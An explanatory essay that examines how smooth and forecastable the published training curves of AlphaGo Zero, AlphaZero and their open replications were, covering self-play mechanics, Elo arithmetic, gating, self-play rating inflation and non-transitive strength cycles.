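# How predictable were the training curves of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and their open replications?

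## Self-play training and the Elo scale

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are game-playing programs from DeepMind, a Google-owned AI laboratory in London. Both began with random moves and reached superhuman strength through self-play, which means they generated their own training data by playing against themselves, without human games. AlphaGo Zero plays Go, an East Asian game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid and compete to surround the larger area. AlphaZero applies nearly the same method to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

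AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero followed AlphaGo, which had learned partly from records of human games. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016. Plaat (2020) recalls in *Learning to Play* that experts in computer games had expected even grandmaster-level play to be at least ten years away. DeepMind published training curves for the two self-play programs. The curves plot playing strength against hours or the amount of training, and each point shows the strength of a checkpoint, a saved copy of the program's neural network at one moment in training. We can use these curves to ask whether someone with only the early checkpoints could have forecast superhuman play.

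DeepMind's curves appear in three papers. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) presented AlphaZero as a preprint. The final version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018), used a Go run of 13 days, compared with 34 hours in the preprint.

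DeepMind released neither its code nor its trained networks, so other people rebuilt them. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, reimplemented AlphaZero for Go at Facebook and published the code, networks and self-play games. Gian-Carlo Pascutto started Leela Zero, which runs on processor time that volunteers donate. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) lists it among the open programs that copy the AlphaZero approach. KataGo follows that approach less closely, since Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, kept the basic loop but changed a good deal around it so that learning would take less computing. KataGo's training continued long after the run in that paper, and by the time of *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) it had used about thirty times as much computing.

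| Project | Who | When | Board games | Self-play games | Open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | DeepMind | 2017 | Go | 4.9 million (3-day run); 29 million (40-day run) | Closed |
| AlphaZero | DeepMind | 2017 preprint, 2018 final paper | Go, chess, shogi | Preprint: 21 million Go, 44 million chess, 24 million shogi | Closed, apart from pseudocode |
| ELF OpenGo | Facebook AI Research | 2018–2019 | Go | About 20 million | Open |
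| Leela Zero | Gian-Carlo Pascutto and volunteers | From 2017 | Go | Open-ended | Open |
| KataGo | David Wu, Jane Street | From 2019 | Go | 4.2 million in the 19-day run | Open |

### The self-play loop

Each of the five projects trains one neural network that takes a board position as input and produces two outputs. The first, p, is a list of probabilities, one for every possible move. In Go there are 362, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The second, v, is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates who will win, from the point of view of the player to move. The network's weights are random at the start of training, so both outputs are useless.

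The program does not play straight from p. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which uses the network to look at possible continuations. The search consists of many simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and walks down the tree of moves, and at every position along the way it takes the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average of the evaluations that earlier simulations found below that move. U is a bonus for moves with few visits:

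U = c × P × √(visits to all moves in this position) / (1 + visits to this move)

Here P is the probability that the network gave the move and c is a constant. Suppose that 100 simulations have passed through a position. Leaving c aside, a move with P = 0.4 and 39 visits has a bonus of 0.4 × 10 / 40 = 0.1. A move with P = 0.05 and no visits has a bonus of 0.05 × 10 / 1 = 0.5, so the search will soon try it. If the move turns out badly, its Q drops and later simulations follow other moves.

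When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the resulting v updates the averages along the path. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds, and AlphaZero ran 800. Each move's share of the visits gives a second set of move probabilities, π. These usually pick much stronger moves than p does, because the search looks several moves ahead.

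The program plays a whole game this way, with the same network on both sides. To keep the games varied, AlphaGo Zero chose its first 30 moves at random in proportion to their visits. After that it always played the most visited move. It also added random noise to the probabilities at the top of the tree, so that every legal move had some chance of being tried. When the game ends, the program stores each position with the π that the search found there and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move in that position went on to win and −1 if that player lost. In chess and shogi, z is 0 for a draw.

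In the last stage, training, the program draws positions from recent games and adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z. A training step is one update on one batch of positions, with 2,048 positions per batch in AlphaGo Zero and 4,096 in AlphaZero. The search then uses the improved network to produce better moves, which become the next targets.

The projects differ in how they decide which checkpoint generates self-play games. AlphaGo Zero saves a new checkpoint every 1,000 training steps and plays it against the best one so far in 400 test games. The new checkpoint replaces the best one only if it wins more than 55% of them, a rule called gating. The margin makes it less likely that a checkpoint is promoted by luck. If the games are independent, one that is only as good as the old checkpoint will pass about one time in forty. KataGo's gate is looser, requiring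 100 wins in 200 games. AlphaZero has no gate and always generates games with the latest weights.

### The loss function

A loss function is the quantity that training tries to make small. Silver and colleagues give AlphaGo Zero's as

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over all moves a, θ stands for the weights of the network, and c is a small constant, unrelated to the one in the search. AlphaZero uses the same expression.

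The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. If the network predicted v = 0.4 and the player won, the term is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. If the player lost, it is (−1 − 0.4)² = 1.96.

The second term, the cross-entropy, measures how far the network's move probabilities p are from the search's probabilities π. It is smallest when p equals π and grows quickly when the network gave a low probability to a move that the search visited often. For example, a move that received 80% of the visits adds 0.18 to the loss if the network had also given it 80%, but 1.84 if the network had given it only 10%.

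The third term is the sum of the squares of all the weights, multiplied by c, which was 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero. It penalises large weights, which discourages the network from memorising recent games. KataGo's loss has the same basic form, but Wu replaces the squared error with a cross-entropy and adds several prediction targets, including which player will own each point of the board at the end of the game.

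Progress in self-play can't be read directly from the loss because the targets change during training. As the network improves, so does the search, and the opponent, which is the same network, gets harder to beat. As the program went from random to superhuman play in the ELF OpenGo run, its error in predicting the winner fell early on, rose again and then stayed level, according to Tian and colleagues. Measuring progress therefore requires playing checkpoints against each other or an outside opponent and converting the results into a rating.

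### Elo ratings

The usual rating is the one that Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised for chess players. Coulom (2008), in *Whole-History Rating*, the paper that DeepMind cites for its scale, starts from a player's underlying strength, which is 10^(R/400) for a player with rating R. The chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. A line of algebra turns this into

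E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is A's rating minus B's and E is A's expected score, with a draw counting as half a win. Only the difference D enters the formula. Adding 1,000 points to everybody changes no prediction, so an Elo number means nothing until somebody ties the scale to a known player.

E is 50% when the ratings are equal, 64% with a gap of 100 points, and 76% with a gap of 200 (1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)) = 1 / 1.316). A gap of 400 points gives 91%. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* introduces the system with this gap, at which the stronger player is ten times more likely to win than to lose.

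The University at Buffalo course notes *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) explain where the number 400 comes from. The US Chess Federation already sorted its players into classes 200 points wide, and Elo wanted a gap of one class to mean a score of 75%, which requires odds of exactly 3 to 1. With 400 in the formula, a 200-point gap gives odds of √10 to 1, or about 3.16 to 1, and a score of 75.97%. The figures 75% and 76% therefore both refer to the same scale.

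The formula also runs backwards, from a match result to a rating gap:

D = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E))

An early version of ELF OpenGo beat Leela Zero 980 games to 18, a win rate of 98.2%. Those are odds of 54.4 to 1, and 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds gives an Elo difference of 694, which Tian and colleagues round to 700.

At this end of the scale, small differences in score become large differences in rating. A 99.0% win rate corresponds to a gap of 798 points, about 100 more than a 98.2% win rate, although the two differ by only eight wins in a thousand games. A perfect score has no finite rating. BayesElo, the program DeepMind used to compute its ratings, handles this by starting from the assumption that players are probably close in strength, so a large gap appears only after many games. *Bayesian Elo Rating*, Coulom's documentation for the program, gives an example in which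 two players are rated 82 points apart after a single win and 338 points apart after ten wins out of ten.

The same curvature affects how sudden an advance looks. A program that gains a steady 100 Elo points an hour would score 1% against a fixed opponent eight hours before drawing level, 9% four hours before, and 91% four hours after. Someone following only the match results would see hours of near-total defeat and then a rapid takeover, even though the same run is a straight line on the Elo plot.

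Draws also distort the scale. Silver and colleagues (2018) report that AlphaZero played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, and won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. That is a score of 57.45%, which the formula converts to a gap of only 52 points. In the same paper, AlphaZero won 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero and lost 39%, which gives a larger gap of 78 points despite the many losses. DeepMind notes that the many draws in high-level chess tend to compress the scale. Ratings from chess and Go curves are therefore hard to compare point for point.

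The win probability formula in the AlphaZero preprint (Silver and colleagues) contains a misprint. It uses the exponential function, exp, instead of a power of 10, but keeps the constant at 1/400. As printed, it gives a player with a 200-point lead a win probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)), or 62%. The AlphaGo Zero paper has the same formula in its methods section, but one of its figure captions equates a 200-point gap with a 75% chance of winning. Coulom's documentation for BayesElo uses the power of 10, which agrees with the caption.

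DeepMind's match results also support the base-10 formula. AlphaGo Zero's final rating was 327 points above that of AlphaGo Master, an earlier DeepMind program. For that gap, the base-10 formula predicts a score of 87% and the printed formula predicts 69%. AlphaGo Zero won their match 89–11. This is a loose test because the match allowed much more thinking time than the games behind the ratings, but it leaves little doubt that the software used the base-10 formula.

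### DeepMind's reference ratings

To place AlphaGo Zero on a scale with familiar opponents, Silver and colleagues ran a tournament among DeepMind's own programs at five seconds per move. They fixed the ratings of AlphaGo Fan and three older Go programs at values from earlier work. They also fed in the results of the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, since ratings from self-play alone would have come out unrealistically high. The four ratings that recur in discussions of the curves are these:

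- AlphaGo Fan, 3,144, beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015.
- AlphaGo Lee, 3,739, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.
- AlphaGo Master, 4,858, beat leading human professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017.
- AlphaGo Zero, 5,185 after its 40-day run, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11.

By the formula, AlphaGo Lee should score 97% against AlphaGo Fan, and AlphaGo Master should lose to AlphaGo Lee about once in 600 games. A gap as wide as the second is almost impossible to measure in a direct match, so the rating depends heavily on the other programs in the tournament. The human end of the scale is also weakly supported, because it is based on two short matches.

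A rating on this scale describes a network together with its search. In the same tournament, AlphaGo Zero's final network played without search, choosing the move with the highest p, and was rated 3,055, a little below AlphaGo Fan and 2,130 points below the full program. Strength continues to rise with more search. Tian and colleagues found that doubling the number of simulations added about 200 points to the rating of the final ELF OpenGo network. Thinking time also differs between DeepMind's plots. The AlphaGo Zero training curves come from games at 0.4 seconds per move, the AlphaZero curves from games at one second, and the four ratings above from games at five seconds.

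### Smooth, forecastable and fast

Silver and colleagues write that learning "progressed smoothly throughout training" in the three-day run, and that AlphaGo Zero "surprisingly" overtook AlphaGo Lee after just 36 hours. These statements are compatible because the first is about how smooth the curve was and the second is about how quickly it rose.

A curve is smooth if successive checkpoints differ by small amounts, with no jumps or drops larger than the noise in the test games. Anyone with the finished curve can check this.

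A training curve is forecastable if someone who has only its early part can predict the later part to within a useful margin. Smoothness helps but does not guarantee this. Two smooth curves may be indistinguishable for the first day, after which one levels off below the best humans and the other keeps rising. A jagged curve may still be forecastable if it fluctuates around a steady trend. A within-run forecast uses earlier checkpoints of the same run. A between-run forecast uses older runs to predict a new one, perhaps with more hardware or a better method, so it can fail even when each curve is easy to extend.

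How fast these systems seem to have learned depends on whether training is measured in hours, steps or games. If AlphaGo Zero trained at an even pace, it completed some 350,000 training steps in its first 36 hours and produced about 350 checkpoints, each of which DeepMind could have tested during training. AlphaZero overtook Elmo, the 2017 computer champion at shogi, in less than two hours. At the average rate of that run, it played almost four million games in two hours.

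## How smooth DeepMind's published curves are

DeepMind published a strength curve for each of its two AlphaGo Zero runs and for AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go. By eye they all look smooth. They start steeply, bend, and then rise slowly until training stops. To find out how much that impression is worth, we need a stricter test. A curve passes it if

- it has no jumps, so the trend and the noise in the test games can account for the difference between any two neighbouring checkpoints;
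- it has no long reversals, so a drop below an earlier peak lasts only a few checkpoints;
- its slope changes gradually, over dozens of checkpoints.

The noise in the measured ratings depends on the number of test games. AlphaGo Zero tested each checkpoint in 400 games. In a match of that length between equal players, the win rate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, or about 17 Elo. Two equally strong checkpoints will appear to differ by more than 35 Elo about one time in twenty, but a gap of 100 Elo would reflect a real change in strength.

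The printed plots are too coarse to apply this test in full. The curve of the three-day run starts well below zero and ends above 4,000, so a drop of 100 points would take up about 2% of its height or less, even though a program that had dropped that far would score only 36% against its earlier version. A reader can rule out collapses of several hundred points but could easily miss smaller ones.

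### AlphaGo Zero's two runs

The three-day run trained a network of 20 stacked blocks, each a group of layers, over 4.9 million games and 700,000 training steps. Silver and colleagues report that the run did not suffer from the "oscillations or catastrophic forgetting" that earlier work on self-play had led people to expect. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old skills as a network learns new ones.

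The rating climbs steeply for about the first day and then slows. It reached AlphaGo Lee's 3,739 at 36 hours, exactly halfway through the run. The only figure we have for the end of the run is a reading from the plot of about 4,350, given by Uberdude (2018) in *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science*, a thread on a Go forum. The second half of the run therefore added roughly 600 points, or 17 an hour. The first half added more than 3,700 points, or over 100 an hour, because the curve starts below zero.

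AlphaGo Zero generated its games in iterations of 25,000, so its three-day run had 196 iterations, or one every 22 minutes. We estimate that the average gain per iteration was at least 38 Elo points in the first half of the run and about 6 in the second. The second figure is much smaller than the noise in a 400-game match, so late in the run nobody could have told from two neighbouring checkpoints whether the program was still improving. They would have had to compare checkpoints several hours apart.

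The 40-day run started again from random weights with a 40-block network and played 29 million games over 3.1 million steps. Its curve has the same shape, with a much longer slow part. Silver and Hassabis (2017) write in *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement, that each iteration improved performance "by a small amount". In an October 2017 Reddit Q&A with DeepMind's David Silver and Julian Schrittwieser, one participant said the run drew level with AlphaGo Master at about day 23. If that is right, the last 17 days added the 327 points that separate the two programs, or about 19 a day, compared with more than 200 a day before.

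These figures are approximate, as the plot of the 40-day run illustrates. DeepMind's page puts the plot's two horizontal lines at about 3,500 for AlphaGo Lee and 4,750 for AlphaGo Master, but the ratings in the paper are 3,739 and 4,858. Values read from the plot may therefore be off by one or two hundred points.

The program was still improving at the end of the curve. When a reader asked why DeepMind stopped at 40 days, Silver answered that it was "a question of people and resources and priorities".

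### AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go

DeepMind plotted AlphaZero's strength over 700,000 training steps for each of three games. The curves rise without any visible jump or lasting fall. They differ mainly in how much they gain after passing the reference opponent, which we can estimate from the final matches instead of the plots.

In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after 300,000 steps. At the end of training, it won 28 and drew 72 of the 100 games in Silver and colleagues' preprint, a score of 64% and a lead of 100 Elo points. The 1,000-game match in the final paper gave a lead of 52 points. The last 400,000 steps, more than half of the run, therefore added roughly 50 to 100 points.

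The shogi curve kept rising for longer. AlphaZero overtook Elmo after 110,000 steps and finished by scoring 91% against it in both versions of the paper, a lead of about 400 Elo points. In Go, the run in the final paper passed AlphaGo Lee after 74,000 steps. Uberdude puts its final rating at about 4,500. Adding AlphaZero's 78-point lead over the three-day AlphaGo Zero to the latter's rating of 4,350 gives about 4,430. By either estimate, AlphaZero gained roughly 700 points after passing AlphaGo Lee.

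That is roughly 13 to 25 points per 100,000 steps in chess, 70 in shogi and 110 to 120 in Go. Some of the difference arises because draws compress chess ratings. The programs also had far more time per move in the matches than the one second used for the curves. But all three curves have the same general shape, with most of the gain early in the run.

### The milestones

DeepMind's milestones fall at very different points in the runs. Silver and colleagues give the AlphaGo Zero milestones only in time, so the table is based on the assumption that each of those runs kept an even pace.

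| Run | Opponent overtaken | Time | Training steps | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 3-day | AlphaGo Lee | 36 of 72 hours | about 350,000 of 700,000 | 50% |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day | AlphaGo Master | about day 23 of 40 | about 1.8 of 3.1 million | about 57% |
| AlphaZero, chess | Stockfish | 4 of 9 hours | 300,000 of 700,000 | 43% |
| AlphaZero, shogi | Elmo | 2 of 12 hours | 110,000 of 700,000 | 16% |
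| AlphaZero, Go (2017 preprint) | AlphaGo Lee | 8 of 34 hours | 165,000 of 700,000 | 24% |
| AlphaZero, Go (2018 paper) | AlphaGo Lee | 30 hours of 13 days | 74,000 of 700,000 | 11% |

The rating of each of these opponents is a horizontal line that DeepMind drew across the plot, and the curve doesn't change when it crosses one. When it crosses depends on how strong the opponent was. If AlphaGo Lee had been 100 points stronger, the three-day run would have passed it one to six hours later, judging by the average slopes of the run's two halves.

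Silver and colleagues were surprised by the 36 hours because they were comparing AlphaGo Zero with other programs. They point out that AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. Earlier Go programs that learned from self-play, NeuroGo and RLGO, had reached only a weak amateur level. Someone who knew those programs had good reason to be surprised, even after watching every checkpoint.

### Two Go runs under one name

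The last two rows of the table describe the same algorithm, game and opponent, but the later run took less than half as many steps and almost four times as many hours. In a post to a mailing list for Go programmers, *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, Yamashita (2019) compared the statistics in the two versions of the paper. The Go run went from 34 hours to 13 days and from 21 million to 140 million self-play games. The number of steps, the 800 simulations per move and all the figures for chess and shogi stayed the same. The printed curves for Go and shogi also looked slightly different. Yamashita asked whether the new numbers were a typo.

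The figures for the later run are probably correct, because they imply similar speeds. The run took 74,000 steps in its first 30 hours, or about 2,500 an hour, and 700,000 steps in 13 days, or about 2,200 an hour. The preprint's run went at 20,600 steps an hour by either calculation. DeepMind seems to have trained AlphaZero on Go again at about a ninth of the speed.

It is less clear why Go took 34 hours in the preprint and 13 days in the final paper. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), the announcement of the final paper, says that the amount of training "depends on the style and complexity of the game". That may explain why Go took longer than chess, but not why the time for Go changed. The final paper also lists 16 chips for training the networks where the preprint lists 64, but it does so for all three games, and the times for chess and shogi did not change.

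The later run may have needed fewer steps because its positions came from more games. Both runs trained on 2.9 billion positions (700,000 batches of 4,096), which is about 137 positions per self-play game in the preprint's run and about 20 in the later run. Positions from the same game resemble each other and share one result, so a batch drawn from more games contains more new information. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the network's weights, may also have played a part. The preprint used the same starting rate for chess, shogi and Go, but in the final paper Silver and colleagues list the learning-rate schedule among the few settings that differed between the three.

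Counting the three-day AlphaGo Zero run, three DeepMind training runs went from random play to the level of AlphaGo Lee. The game counts are based on the assumption that each run produced games at a steady rate.

| Run | Hours | Training steps | Positions trained on | Self-play games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 3-day | 36 | about 350,000 | about 720 million | about 2.5 million |
| AlphaZero, 2017 preprint | 8 | 165,000 | 676 million | about 5 million |
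| AlphaZero, 2018 paper | 30 | 74,000 | 303 million | about 14 million |

AlphaGo Zero needed the fewest games, the preprint's run the fewest hours, and the 2018 run the fewest steps. AlphaGo Zero needed fewer games because it turned every position into eight by rotating and reflecting the board, which AlphaZero did not do, and because it searched twice as long for each move. A forecaster who used the number of positions in AlphaGo Zero's run to predict AlphaZero's milestone would have come close for the preprint's run but been wrong by more than a factor of two for the 2018 run.

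The two AlphaZero runs finished at almost the same strength. The preprint's version won 60 of 100 games against the three-day AlphaGo Zero, and the later version won 61% of its games against the same opponent. With a sample of only 100 games, the two versions could still differ by several dozen Elo points, and the matches had different time limits. Even so, an extra 119 million training games made little difference to the result. Both runs had the same number of steps, so steps would have been a better guide to final strength than hours or games.

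### Bends from the learning rate

Cutting the learning rate can bend a training curve. At a high rate, each step moves the weights so far that they keep overshooting good values. After a cut the weights settle, which often brings a quick gain, and then progress tends to slow. A reader unaware of the cut might think the program had discovered something about the game or reached the limit of what it could learn.

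Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero's learning rate started at 0.01, fell to 0.001 after 400,000 steps, and fell to 0.0001 after 600,000. If the three-day run trained at an even pace, those cuts came at about 41 and 62 hours. The program had passed AlphaGo Lee five hours before the first cut, and the main bend in the curve came earlier still, so the cuts cannot have caused either.

In the 40-day run, the same learning-rate cuts fall at about day 5 and day 8, so a change of slope in the first eight days could have come from them. The slow climb past AlphaGo Master happened in the remaining 32 days. That part of the curve is the most useful to a forecaster because the learning rate stayed constant, although such a low rate may itself have held the slope down.

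AlphaZero's curves are harder to check because the preprint omits the steps at which the learning rate was cut. It gives only the starting rate of 0.2 and the three cuts, each to a tenth of the previous value. The flat second half of the chess curve could be partly due to the very small learning rates late in training, as well as to the draws.

### Gating and other reasons for the smoothness

AlphaGo Zero's gating rule protects the run from one kind of reversal, because a checkpoint generates training games only after it beats the current player. Training continues whether or not a checkpoint passes, always from the latest weights and on positions from the most recent 500,000 games. If the network gets worse for a while, it therefore keeps learning from the games of the stronger version.

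The gate may also have made the plotted line look smoother than training was. Silver and colleagues plot "each MCTS player" from each iteration but don't say whether that includes checkpoints that failed the gate. If they plotted only the checkpoints that passed, the line would almost never fall, however much the others varied.

AlphaZero had no gate and its curves show no collapse, so a gate is not necessary for a smooth run. This is only a partial test of how much gating matters, because AlphaZero also differed from AlphaGo Zero in other ways, including its larger batches. Training without a gate does not guarantee a smooth run, since ELF OpenGo also had no gate and its results were noisier.

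In the Reddit discussion with Silver, held before the AlphaZero preprint appeared, several people tried to explain why AlphaGo Zero was so stable. One suggested that the gate was the reason. The essayist who posts as gwern objected that a gate can only preserve improvements, not produce them, and that a network could also decay slowly in ways the test games would miss. Silver credited the tree search, because it gives the network a clearly better player to imitate at each update.

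Thomas Anthony, who had developed a very similar method called Expert Iteration, reported that training remained stable even when his group built the data from scratch at every iteration. The stability may therefore not come from the window of 500,000 games, which makes the training data change slowly because each iteration replaces only 5% of the games. Training also remained stable without random noise at the top of the search tree and without rotated and reflected boards. Anthony, like Silver, concluded that the search was responsible. A program that plays itself without search can learn to aim for positions that its opponent handles badly, and discover only later that better replies exist. With search, it tends to find those replies before the network has learned to aim for such positions.

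Silver wrote that DeepMind's first attempts at learning purely from self-play had been "quite unstable", so before the successful run a forecaster would have had to allow for a curve that rose for a day and then collapsed. The smooth curves are evidence about DeepMind's final method, and the curves from its abandoned attempts would probably have looked different.

### Repeatability

Each curve comes from one run, and one smooth run might be luck. Silver and colleagues address this in one sentence of the final AlphaZero paper, citing a supplementary figure. They write that the algorithm "achieved similar performance in all independent runs", which they say suggests that its high performance is repeatable. The sentence doesn't state how many runs there were or how much they differed.

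The two Go runs also give some evidence about repeatability, though DeepMind did not present them as a test of it. They ended at nearly the same strength, consistent with the claim, but passed AlphaGo Lee at 165,000 and 74,000 steps. In shogi the milestone stayed at 110,000 steps in both versions of the paper, even though Yamashita noticed small changes in the curve. It seems that DeepMind could repeat a run closely when it kept the settings fixed, and that changing the supply of games or the learning rate could move a milestone a long way without much effect on the final result.

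DeepMind had also trained AlphaGo Zero before the two published runs, but it did not publish strength curves for that training. It tuned the search with a network from "a preliminary run" and compared network designs on games from an earlier run.

### What DeepMind kept

Outsiders can't settle these questions by measuring the curves again, because DeepMind released neither the ratings behind the plots nor the checkpoints. The data statement in the AlphaGo Zero paper lists only two collections of human games, which DeepMind used to test how well the network predicted human moves and results. Silver said the codebase was too intricate to release.

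DeepMind released sample games, but they provide little information about the curves. For the 40-day run, DeepMind divided training into 20 periods and released one game from each, in which the best player of the period played itself. The forum thread *AlphaGo Zero* quotes that description from the files. If the periods were equally long, that is one game every two days. A game between two copies of the same player also doesn't show whether that player was stronger than the previous one. For AlphaZero, DeepMind's download page has 210 chess games against Stockfish and 100 shogi games against Elmo, but no Go games.

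With 50 checkpoints from the three-day run, anyone could have played them against each other and against outside programs, put error bars on the ratings and looked for small drops in strength. They could also have tested separate skills, such as reading the long capturing sequences called ladders, which AlphaGo Zero learned surprisingly late. Researchers with access to AlphaZero later did similar work for chess in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), which examines how its play changed over full training runs.

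## A rising self-play rating and real improvement

DeepMind did not release its checkpoints, but Facebook and the Leela Zero project published theirs, so outsiders could test those against each other and against other programs. These tests matter because self-play Elo, which adds up the rating gaps between successive checkpoints of one run, can keep rising while the program gets no better against other opponents.

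Suppose a run saves ten checkpoints after its starting network, and each one beats the one before it in 60% of their games. A score of 60% is worth 70.4 Elo points, so the ten steps add up to 704 points, which implies a score of 98% against the starting network. But when the last checkpoint plays the starting network directly, it scores only 80%, a lead of 241 points. The self-play rating overstates the gain almost threefold, even though every match result is correct.

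Adding up the rating gaps works only if odds multiply along the chain. A score of 60% means odds of 3 to 2, so two such steps should give 9 to 4, or 69%. The rules of Go and chess don't guarantee this. In *LZ's progression* (2018), a forum thread about Leela Zero, the user dfan illustrates the problem with a game in which the higher random number wins. Alice draws a number from 1 to 100, Bob from 51 to 150 and Carol from 101 to 200. Bob scores 87.5% against Alice, as does Carol against Bob. Multiplying the odds gives Carol a predicted score of 98% against Alice, but she wins every game.

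The chain understates the difference in that game, but in self-play training it usually overstates it, partly because of luck and partly because a new checkpoint can be good at beating its predecessor without being much better at Go.

### Lucky promotions

Under AlphaGo Zero's gating rule, which Leela Zero also used, a network that is no stronger than the current one passes about one time in forty. When it does, its score of about 55% raises the graph by 35 points. A network that is unlucky by the same amount fails the test and doesn't lower the graph, so the errors don't cancel.

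In the same thread, the user moha describes an extreme case in which a bug makes the program play random moves regardless of which network it loads. A few candidates would still pass by luck, and the graph would keep rising. If one in forty passed, a thousand candidates would produce 25 promotions and add almost 900 points to the rating.

Luck also exaggerates real gains. A network that is truly 5 points stronger should score 50.7%. It can pass the gate only by scoring about 55%, so if it passes, the graph shows a gain of about 35 points.

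Without a gate, every match result is added to the rating, lucky or not, so the errors mostly cancel. Over 60 matches of 400 games each, they would leave the total uncertain by about 130 points in either direction but would not steadily inflate it.

### Non-transitivity

Strength is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Rock-paper-scissors is non-transitive, because paper beats rock, rock beats scissors and scissors beat paper. All three get the same Elo rating, so the formula predicts an even match between paper and rock, although paper always wins.

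Go programs can form similar cycles because Go requires several skills. Uberdude imagines three versions of Leela Zero. A beats B because it reads ladders better, B beats C because it is better at capturing races, and C beats A because it judges positions better. If training moved from C to B to A and then back to C, each new version would beat the last, so the self-play rating would keep rising even though the program ended up where it started.

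*Re-evaluating Evaluation*, a 2018 DeepMind paper by Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, examines a real cycle among two early variants of AlphaGo and an older program called Zen. One variant used AlphaGo's value network, which estimates who will win, and the other used its policy network, which suggests moves. The value variant won 70% of its games against the policy variant, the policy variant won all its games against Zen, and Zen won 60% of its games against the value variant. Elo ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. When Balduzzi and colleagues gave each program two extra numbers to describe its style, they predicted all three winners correctly.

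Checkpoints from a single run can form cycles too. *JiangJun* (2023) describes one in an AlphaZero-style program for xiangqi, or Chinese chess. One checkpoint had a 62% chance of beating a second, which had a 54% chance of beating a third. Under Elo, these figures imply that the first had a 66% chance against the third, but the third was the favourite.

A single opening can distort the ratings. In the mailing-list discussion *CGOS source on github*, Wu (2021) describes a complicated corner sequence called the flying dagger. In some pairings of strong programs, perhaps 30% of games reach it, and the programs' preferences may happen to lead the same program into a blind spot every time. If two otherwise equal programs played it that often and one of them always lost, the overall score would be 65–35, a gap of 108 Elo points.

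How much of this to expect in a strong program is less clear. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In outline, two players identify each other by a code in their early moves, and one then loses on purpose according to a list agreed in advance. A suitable list can produce any pattern of wins and losses. But such strategies are weak, and no sensible training run would produce them. The paper's authors expect cycles to be most common at middling strength and rarer towards perfect play, which gives the space of strategies the shape of a spinning top. They found that shape in nine games, and *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found it in chess games between humans.

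### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues propose a rating called Nash averaging that allows for cycles. It starts from a tournament in which every checkpoint plays every other. Checkpoints can then be combined into a mix, such as 70% of one and 30% of another, from which a player is drawn at random. There is always at least one mix, called a Nash equilibrium, that no other mix beats on average. If there are several, the method uses the most evenly spread. A checkpoint's rating is its average result against that mix, measured in log-odds, the logarithm of its odds of winning.

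If one checkpoint beats all the others, the mix consists of that checkpoint alone, and every other checkpoint's rating depends on its results against that one. In rock-paper-scissors, the mix is a third of each move, and all three moves get a rating of 0. No checkpoint can rate above 0, because none beats the mix on average.

Nash averaging also ignores duplicates. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 99% probability, then by symmetry all three have the same Elo rating. Adding a second copy of C gives B one more opponent that it beats and A one more that it loses to, so an Elo fit rates B about 180 points above A, although no player has changed. Nash averaging splits C's third of the mix between the two copies and leaves every rating at 0. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) also describes this as a strength of the method. This property is useful for training runs, where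 neighbouring checkpoints are nearly copies of each other.

Under Nash averaging, a weakness that no entrant can exploit has no effect on the ratings, and a small change in the results can abruptly shift the mix from several players to one. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that when the method rates programs on a set of tasks, it may use only a few of the tasks, even when there is plenty of data on the rest.

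### ELF OpenGo's main run

Tian and colleagues applied both kinds of rating to their main run. They trained a 20-block network, the size DeepMind used in its three-day run, for 1.5 million minibatches. That took about 20 million self-play games and 16 days, with 2,000 GPUs playing games and 8 training the network. The learning rate started at 0.01, and they divided it by 10 after 500,000 minibatches and again after 1 million.

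The run had no gate. A game took about an hour, and a new checkpoint appeared every 10 to 15 minutes, so a game could start with one checkpoint and finish with a later one. Early on, the network overestimated White's chances and resigned too soon as Black, which left little variety in the training games. The software corrected this by sampling equal numbers of Black wins and White wins.

Tian and colleagues computed self-play Elo twice, from checkpoints 25,000 minibatches apart and from checkpoints 50,000 apart. Both curves rose fairly steadily, but the closer spacing gave higher ratings. If the Elo formula held exactly, two short steps would add up to one long one and the curves would match, so the gap between them is a sign that the formula fails. Lucky promotions can't explain the gap because there was no gate. More likely, each checkpoint did especially well against its immediate predecessors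 because it had trained on their games.

Inflation may not explain all of the difference between the curves. Early in the run, a checkpoint probably won almost every game against one from 50,000 minibatches before. No finite rating gap corresponds to a perfect score, so any cap on the gap would make the curve with the wider spacing too low.

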